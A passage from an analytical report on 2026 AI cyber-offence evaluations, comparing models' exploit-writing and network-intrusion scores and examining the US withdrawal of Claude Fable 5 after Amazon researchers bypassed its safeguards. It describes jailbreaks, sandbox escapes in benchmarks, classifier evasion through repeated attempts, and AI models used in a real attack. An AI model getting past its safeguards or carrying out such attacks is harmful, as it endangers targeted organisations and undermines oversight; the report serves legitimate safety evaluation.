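| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

Mythos Preview's lead grows with each stage. It triggered about a third more flaws than GPT-5.5, got beyond the sandbox on ten times as many, and was the only one of the nine models to produce a complete exploit under these conditions. Chance can't plausibly explain that last result, because zero successes in 41 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, and 18 in 41 with a rate between 30% and 59%.

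Lee and Brumley found little sign that Mythos Preview succeeded because of a bigger budget, although it cost four times as much per attempt as GPT-5.5. The weaker models stopped making progress at widely varying points, often with many turns left, which suggests that they lacked the ability to continue. Mythos Preview spent most of the time in its successful attempts on the last two stages, which the other models almost never reached.

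The exploits were also unusually good. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he and another exploit's author had once discussed the same plan and quickly dismissed it as too complex.

Anthropic's May evaluations added two tests. On ExploitGym, with a two-hour limit per flaw, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of 898 flaws and Opus 4.6 for 15. Including exploits that used a different flaw from the intended one raises the totals to 226 and 36, which lowers the ratio from about ten to about six. In SCONE-bench, models try to steal simulated money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. A score in dollars can exaggerate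 a lead, because one valuable contract may account for most of the difference.

These two tests provide less evidence about whether the ability was distinctive. The SCONE-bench results cover only Anthropic's models, and the comparison with Opus 4.6 shows how much Anthropic had improved, not how far ahead of its competitors it was. Cheng and colleagues themselves describe Mythos Preview as one of two models that could often write exploits for the Linux kernel, so even in May another model shared part of its exploit-writing ability.

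### Epoch AI's index and its vulnerability counts

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index called the Cyber-ECI. The method uses the pattern of scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that were tested on different sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI then measured how far each new model was above the trend since early 2025.

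Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), meaning that a model this capable would have arrived about 7 months later if progress had followed the trend. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but Epoch AI still concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at exploit development, and the ExploitBench results support that.

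Epoch AI had to make many judgements to build the index. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws could lead to code execution, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks. Mythos Preview's 157 exploits therefore count as about 27% instead of 17%. Some scores are for a single attempt, while others give credit if any of 8 or 16 attempts succeeds. Epoch AI read several values off published charts. It also had to leave out Mythos Preview's completions of Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the average number of steps. The index may therefore understate the model's lead.

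Much of the evidence for the jump comes from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges. Anthropic ran its own models on the first three, although ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts. Only the ranges were run entirely by others, and they provide the weakest statistical evidence of the four.

For vulnerability discovery, Epoch AI had no comparable set of benchmarks and relied on its counts of newly recorded flaws, such as the one showing a 262% rise in May. These counts reflect both the model's ability and the effort that went into using it. Suppose a company's old model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 spent, so a monthly budget of $10,000 yields ten flaws. If free credits let the company spend $36,000, it finds 36 with the same model. It would also find 36 if it kept its old budget and switched to a model 3.6 times as productive, so the public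 record would be the same in both cases.

Real organisations probably experienced some of both, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the spending that Anthropic's credits had funded. Flaws can also be recorded well after they are discovered, so monthly totals don't exactly match the months in which a model was in use. Separating ability from spending would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget, or having the partners publish what each finding cost. Epoch AI concluded more narrowly that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

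### Conditions that change a score

A model's score can change considerably with the harness. Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 a second time with encouragement to use its full budget, and it gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. With the same encouragement, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors. Mythos Preview dropped from 18 complete exploits to 16. When GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, it completed one exploit it had previously missed, at about a fifth of the usual cost.

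Developers can make their model look better by choosing the most favourable set-up or by combining several. Lee and Brumley's main comparison lists Mythos Preview with 18 of 41 successes on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's account lists 21 of 41, counting a success with or without encouragement. Both figures are correct, and GPT-5.5 has no successes on either basis. But a difference of three could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

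Testers also have to decide which limit to apply equally to every model. ExploitGym gives every model two hours, which penalises a model if its provider's servers are slow that day. Lee and Brumley note that the number of turns models completed in those two hours varied about eightfold. Their own limit of 300 turns avoids this, but lets an expensive model spend far more money than a cheap one. A third option is to limit tokens, but AISI found that recent models gain more than older ones from a larger token allowance, so a limit tends to hide progress.

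A larger token budget may explain why Mythos 5 did better on one of the institute's own tests in December than in July. In July no model had finished Doing Life, the network with antivirus software on every machine, and Mythos 5 had got no further than step 21 of 23. By December, Mythos 5 had finished it in 2 of 10 attempts. The December tests allowed 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the institute's usual limit earlier in the year. Luck or a change to the harness could also have contributed, but the model's underlying capability had presumably not changed.

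Scores on CyScenarioBench, the security firm Irregular's test of long attacks, show a similar drift. When Mythos 5 launched in June, it scored 36.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%. In Anthropic's July system card, the same models scored 47.0% and 24.4%. Mythos 5 scored roughly twice as high as Opus 4.8 both times, but a comparison between Mythos 5 and a competitor's model could easily come out differently depending on which month's score was used.

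How testers treat safeguards can matter more than any of this. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks with its safety classifier off, and the classifier would block 40 of those 80. A tester who switches the classifier off reports 80, and one who leaves it on and counts every block as a failure reports 40. If a weaker fallback model takes over the blocked tasks and solves 10 of them, the product scores 50. A competing model that has no classifier and solves 60 tasks would rank behind the first model if the tester uses the 80 figure, but ahead of it if the tester uses 40 or 50.

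Lee and Brumley accessed the public models through ordinary developer interfaces and Mythos Preview through a special agreement with Anthropic, so safeguards may have limited what some of the public models did. To check for this, they scanned the transcripts for refusals. GPT-5.5 reached every stage except the last on one flaw, so its safeguards did not block all exploit attempts. Safeguards might still account for a small part of the gap between the public models and Mythos Preview.

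Saturated tests cause the opposite error. The best models all score close to the maximum, so unequal models look alike. The highest achievable score may be well below 100% if some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, was saturated by the spring. Newer tests soon had the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's annual AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

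### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags behind leading closed models by finding the earliest closed one with similar results and counting the months between the two release dates. Its first public estimate, in July, was 4 to 7 months. For most of 2025 its internal estimate had been 6 to 10 months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. On these, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. The upper figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The institute gives less weight to the ranges because it has few of them. It also notes that its estimate mostly reflects the period before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the estimate does not show that open-weight models would match those larger jumps as quickly.

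GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than the closed models it matched. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with an open-weight model, and the lag in months does not reflect this.

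#### Kimi K3 in July

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out the same month. K3's score of 32%, against an average of 76% for the leading US models, came from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored 24%. According to NIST, K3 did not complete an exploit for any of the 41 flaws, so its whole score came from partial progress. The leading models completed exploits for 20 on average. For an attacker who needs a finished exploit, the gap between K3 and the leading models was therefore much wider than the gap in their scores.

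K3 came closer on The Last Ones, where it completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the range once in ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in AISI's April test, which used the same token limit. By that comparison, K3, released in July, was about five months behind, in line with the institute's general estimate.

The testers switched off the US models' safeguards but ran K3 as Moonshot supplied it. K3's safeguards did not interfere with the tests, so this is still a reasonable comparison of the models' underlying capability, but not of what the public could get from each one.

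Shen notes that the leading US models in the comparison were unnamed. They averaged 20 exploits, about the same as Mythos Preview in May. If the group included OpenAI's models, Anthropic had lost most of its lead in exploit writing within two months, but the average doesn't show this if the group was mostly Anthropic's own models.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform comparably to Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Moonshot had already removed cyber material from the model's training data. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the individual results.

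| Range | Starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a network with basic protections | Finished 3 of 10 | Finished 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside the network, with one vulnerable website exposed | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no planted route | Finished 0 of 12 | Finished 0 of 12 |

K3.1 Pro finished one more attempt than Mythos 5 on each of the first two ranges, but this is no evidence that it is better, and the results don't prove that the models are equal. If Mythos 5's true success rate on Doing Life were 50% and K3.1 Pro's were 25%, K3.1 Pro would still do at least as well in about one comparison in six. The average number of steps, 20 for K3.1 Pro and 19 for Mythos 5, is stronger evidence that the models perform similarly. AISI accepts that it could have missed a modest difference.

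Both models used the same harness. The institute again disabled the closed model's safeguards and left the open-weight model as released. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each of its successful runs cost about $42. The tests did not cover exploit development, so they don't show whether K3.1 Pro had caught up on the skill in which the Mythos models stood out most.

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and the institute concluded that the lag had broadly held. The lag is about six and a half months if measured from the April announcement of Mythos Preview, which the institute had judged in July to be similar to Mythos 5 in its ability to attack a small business network. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's files only in November, some weeks after it started offering the model through its own service. The November date is the relevant one for someone who wants a copy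 that nobody can monitor.

### The autumn models

OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Neither condition depends on what other companies' models can do, so a model could be Critical without having any distinctive capability. This makes OpenAI's category more stable than Anthropic's rule on vulnerability discovery.

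GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). About four months earlier, in May, no public model had completed a single exploit in the benchmark's main comparison. Contamination may explain some of the improvement. The benchmark's 41 flaws are public, and Lee and Brumley had posted transcripts of the public models' attempts, so later models could have trained on this material. OpenAI recognised the risk and built a private test from recently disclosed flaws. During that test, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it can't have memorised.

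Irregular independently tested GPT-6 Astra and compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. One of Irregular's test suites, FrontierCyber, has models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, which helps fill the gap Epoch AI found in discovery benchmarks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
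| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Later models still have room to improve on the elite challenges. The difficulty labels are rough, however, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. GPT-6 Astra's 59% on CyScenarioBench is also above the 47.0% Anthropic reported for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5's score differed by ten points between two reports, so the comparison between the two OpenAI models, both tested by Irregular, is more reliable.

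Zero Energy has shown the clearest difference between models so far. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models finished the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

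Small samples are enough when the results differ this much. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 76%, while Mythos 5's 12 failures imply a rate of at most about 24%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If the institute fixed the error before it tested Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro, those two had a somewhat harder task, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 12 successes and none.

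However, the Astra models stand out only among the models AISI has tested so far, so the result does not establish that only OpenAI's models have this ability. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. When AISI published the Astra results on 1 December, it had not yet tested other companies' newest models on the range, but said it expected to.

### How long each lead lasted

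A claim that a model has a distinctive capability applies to a particular date. The table lists four achievements that only one model or one company had made when testers first reported them.

| Achievement | First reported for | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.5 by May, and the open-weight Kimi K3 in July |
| Completing exploits for about half of ExploitBench | Mythos Preview, May | Average of the leading US models by July, and a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra in September |
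| Finishing Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May | Still the only model to have done so in July |
| Finishing Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed |

The first lead barely counts as one, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The second lead was real but had ended by September. The third lasted at least two months, but few people could challenge it, because AISI runs the range and decides which models to test.

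In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models of Mythos Preview's ability would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. For attacks on small networks, this happened sooner. Anthropic began selling Opus 5 to the public, with safeguards, in July, and AISI found its underlying capability similar to the Mythos models'. K3.1 Pro's files were released in November. The prediction is harder to judge for exploit writing, because GPT-6 Astra has safeguards and AISI did not test K3.1 Pro on that skill.

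These dates also affect what a developer can achieve by restricting a model. If other companies are about to match it, keeping it from the public gives defenders a few months to fix flaws. AISI likewise describes the open-weight lag as time to prepare. It estimates that open-weight models will probably match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

### What ranges without defenders cannot show

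The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure that it can be completed. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

The lack of defenders also makes a range less useful for ranking models. One model might try hundreds of passwords and trigger an alert each time, while another might look around quietly and try two. They would get the same score on The Last Ones if they reached the same step. A competent security team would probably cut off the first model's access within minutes. Two models that tie on AISI's ranges could therefore pose very different risks to a well-defended company.

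The later ranges remove some of these limitations. Doing Life has antivirus software that the models must work around, Doing Life Advanced starts them outside the network, and Zero Energy has no planted route. None of the three has people or automated systems that respond to an intruder, or includes the cloud services that many companies now rely on.

A real attack suggests some of what the ranges miss. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but Epoch AI notes that it and a stronger unreleased model carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, which combined at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The unreleased model may have done the difficult part. Still, the target was a real company with its own security team, and the attack came more than four months before AISI reported that any model had broken into a well-secured simulated network.

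## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release, because researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models could already do everything Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. That was probably true of the examples in Amazon's report. But officials were also worried about what else the bypass might unlock, and Anthropic's comparison with other models is much weaker evidence about that.

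### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A person close to the company, quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic about the bypass first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, but added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

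The government acted only against Anthropic. On the afternoon of 12 June, officials phoned the company and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21pm and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night. The power to require such a licence comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies, and an export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before.

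Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington for talks. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional safety classifier.

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic first made its comparative claim on the day of the suspension, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It described the evidence as a small number of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It named only one such model, GPT-5.5.

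Anthropic published a fuller account on 30 June, writing that Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said its own tests had confirmed that "many less capable models" could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. It also said that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, and it listed eight: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

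The word "many" means that some models may have missed some of the vulnerabilities, whereas none failed the exploit demonstration. Writing exploits is usually harder than finding vulnerabilities, but this demonstration concerned one flaw, which the models may already have been told about, and it was probably far from a finished attack. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told the news site Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the concerns centred on Fable 5 writing proofs of concept, which often only trigger a fault.

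Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models, so its success suggests that the task was easy. A task that every model completes cannot show which one is best. Harder tasks do reveal differences between models, as Anthropic's Firefox test did with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic published no prompts, transcripts or numbers of attempts. A model that "could" produce a result may have done so on the first try or once in fifty. The prompts matter too, because the replications of Mythos Preview's discoveries in April showed how much a hint about where to look can help. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it left the safeguards on its own older models in place. If it turned them off, those models may have done more in the test than a member of the public could get them to do. This matters less for Kimi K2.7, which is an open-weight model.

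### What the comparison supports

The narrowest conclusion is that the outputs in Amazon's report were not distinctive, which is what Anthropic's replication tested. If Anthropic reported the replication accurately, this conclusion is sound. A single other model that matched the outputs would have been enough to establish it.

The choice of targets makes the result easier to believe. Anthropic showed the report to security expert Katie Moussouris, who writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used published flaws in open-source code and flaws they had planted in new code. Models may remember published flaws from their training, and planted flaws are often simple, so it would not be surprising if several models found them all.

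Anthropic also concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". The replication supports this for Amazon's examples, but it doesn't show that the technique could not have exposed any such capabilities. Suppose a bypass gave users Mythos 5's full ability to find 100 flaws, 80 of which weaker models could also find. If someone tried it on five of the 100 at random, there would be about a one-in-three chance that weaker models could find all five, so the test would reveal nothing distinctive. Amazon's targets were not a random selection and were probably easier than average, which makes such a result even more likely.

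A better test would use flaws that weaker models are known to miss. During the dispute, thezvi proposed such a comparison in *The Once And Future Fable #3* and expected it to show that the bypass gave attackers no advantage. Anthropic's account of its replication includes no such test. Amazon's report may contain part of the answer, because Moussouris says the researchers tried Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. She does not say how their results differed.

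The replication tested other models, so it provides no evidence that Fable 5's safeguards would hold against other attempts. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But Amazon's researchers found a bypass within two days of the release, so the testing had missed at least a minor gap. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

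Anthropic's description of the gap also changed. On 12 June, according to Axios, its staff told officials that Amazon's findings did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June the company was calling the findings a bypass and had trained a classifier to stop it. It maintained that the bypass had reached only "routine defensive cybersecurity work", which Fable 5 blocks as a precaution. That description fits the finding of known flaws, but it fits the exploit demonstration less well, because Anthropic itself classes exploit development as high-risk in its rules for Fable 5.

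### The administration's case

Administration officials also made a comparison, but of whole models. One told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic had helped create the impression that Mythos stood above other models. Even in its post about restoring Fable 5, it said that Mythos 5 could be used to find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. If the bypass had removed those safeguards, it would hardly matter that the first things Amazon tried were easy.

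Some officials said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. No published evidence supports so broad a claim. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could not search the entire Linux kernel for flaws on request and that Amazon was not claiming it could. He added that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. That was true of the products as Anthropic sold them, but Fable 5 lacked the ability only because of its safeguards, so this is not evidence that the safeguards were intact.

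There may also have been more than one bypass. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround, while Axios said only that at least five other companies had called officials. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. If other companies found different bypasses, Anthropic's replication does not cover them.

Much of the administration's public complaint concerned Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also rejected the argument that the bypass was not serious, saying it let people operate a cyberweapon. A senior White House official told Politico,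 as quoted by the privacy association IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details of the problem.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a better argument for intervention. It argues that if people could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose foreseeable risks large enough that they might prompt government action against any other technology. This argument depends on how easily people could get past the safeguards to Mythos 5's more dangerous abilities, not on whether Amazon's outputs were distinctive. Amazon's tests on known and planted flaws were poorly suited to measuring how easily people could do that.

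Officials had other reasons to act. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. So a more rigorous comparison might not have changed the decision. Anthropic told officials on 12 June that other models could do the same things, but they were not persuaded.

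The comparison doesn't seem to have ended the controls either. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's promises to work with the government on protocols for its models and to report malicious activity. In the letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to restore the licence requirement. This suggests that the new safeguards and promises mattered more than the replication, although the replication may have helped in private.

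### Who had read Amazon's report

Amazon's report is not public, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026). Most of the people who argued about it in public had therefore not read it. Amazon would not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested Anthropic's models.

Anthropic gave a copy of the paper to Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She runs Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling vulnerability reports, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She thought the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive help and that the directive was a misguided response. She told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

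Her factual account is more useful than her verdict because it is the only detailed one from outside the companies and the government. It agrees with Anthropic's on the main points. However, Anthropic chose her, and a reader chosen by the government might have emphasized other parts of the report. According to a passage from The Atlantic reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic is not paying her. The same passage calls the document the White House's report, but Anthropic had said only that it believed the report was the basis for the directive. For the first few days, it was therefore not certain that everyone was discussing the same document. Anthropic later reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, which removes most of that doubt.

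Stamos led an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday 14 June, and Reuters later counted more than 80. The letter said that GPT-5.5, Claude's Opus and Sonnet models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could reproduce the capability that had alarmed officials. Anthropic's replication later had the same result, but it and the letter's claim may not be independent. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the paper, so they could not have repeated its tests exactly. Stamos had spoken with the technical staff involved, and the letter's claim may have been based partly on those conversations.

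The letter also made the broader claim that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. This is plausible for vulnerability discovery, but for exploit development it conflicts with the best evidence available at the time. In the main ExploitBench comparison in May, only Mythos Preview completed any exploits.

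AI Village, a group that has run public contests to break AI safeguards, helped draft the letter. Its own statement, *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), bases its account of the bypass on Anthropic's public statements. Its main argument, which doesn't depend on the report, is that determined attackers can get past any model's guardrails, so the government could not consistently demand perfect resistance from everyone. This is a good objection to a standard of perfection, but the government could still reasonably expect more of a model with greater underlying capability.

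The table shows what each party had seen and what it made public.

| Party | Had it seen Amazon's report? | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Wrote it | Neither the report nor its data |
| US administration | Yes, from Amazon | Statements, but no test results |
| Anthropic | Yes | A summary of its replication, without the data |
| Katie Moussouris | Yes, from Anthropic | A description and her opinion |
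| Other signatories of the open letter | Not when they signed, according to Moussouris | The letter |
| AI Village | Relied on Anthropic's statement | Its own statement |

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sought the missing evidence in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June. They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer or model, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, also had it. They also asked whether the department had evaluated every model against the same standard, and requested the results if it had. A US official later said that the government had run its own tests, but did not say whether these covered any other company's models.

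### The new classifier and the government's testers

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that anything the model reveals in the rest is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no sample size, and the figure covers only that technique. Repeated attempts would also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once about 63% of the time, unless Anthropic's monitoring stopped them first.

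Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If Opus 4.8's own safeguards allow the request, the user may get much the same answer. The new classifier is therefore most useful if the technique could also have given users access to abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, and the published replication did not test for that.

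Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure suggests that a meaningful fix was possible, at least for the exact technique. She was right that it would have a downside, since it caused more false alarms.

Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's initial changes not good enough, which led to further fixes. These accounts could both be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a particular weakness that testers want closed. But both are second-hand, and CAISI does not appear to have published its findings. They also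 cover only the strength of the safeguards, not whether the center thought other models could match what Fable 5 had done.

### Scoring how serious a bypass is

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In a follow-up post after Fable 5's return, it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale rates findings from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), based on four scores. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

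| Part of the score | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary scanners can do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
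| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | The technique is already public |

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the score for capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the finding CJS-0, even if the bypass is broad, easy to use and already public.

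Scoring capability gain requires knowing what an attacker could do without the bypassed model, which means trying other models and tools on the same task. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a large advantage, but one that let a model find the same flaw today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

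By this rule, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's replication is right. But the score depends on what the person reporting the bypass tried. A technique that gets a zero when tested on well-known flaws might get a high score if another tester used it to find an unknown flaw in a popular browser. The draft lets assessors raise a level when a particular output is severe enough, but only once someone has obtained that output. A zero is therefore better understood as "no gain shown so far" than as proof that the bypass is harmless.

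A comparison with existing tools also measures relative danger, which can fall while absolute danger rises. If a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards, a bypass of Fable 5 adds less to what attackers can already do, so the bypass's score drops even though more people can carry out attacks. A relative measure is sensible for deciding which bypasses Anthropic should fix first, but a government trying to protect power grids or banks would also need to know the absolute risk.

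The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had proposed a different four-part assessment on 26 June in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It would cover how many kinds of request a bypass works on, whether the bypass survives long conversations and autonomous work, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could reproduce the bypass. Rating the danger also requires a comparison, because the scale runs from abilities that are already available to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. Under the proposal, CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported bypass and test it on models from across the industry. Anthropic, which wanted its models back on sale, was the only party to describe a comparison in detail in June.

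## Why outsiders struggle to check developers' comparisons

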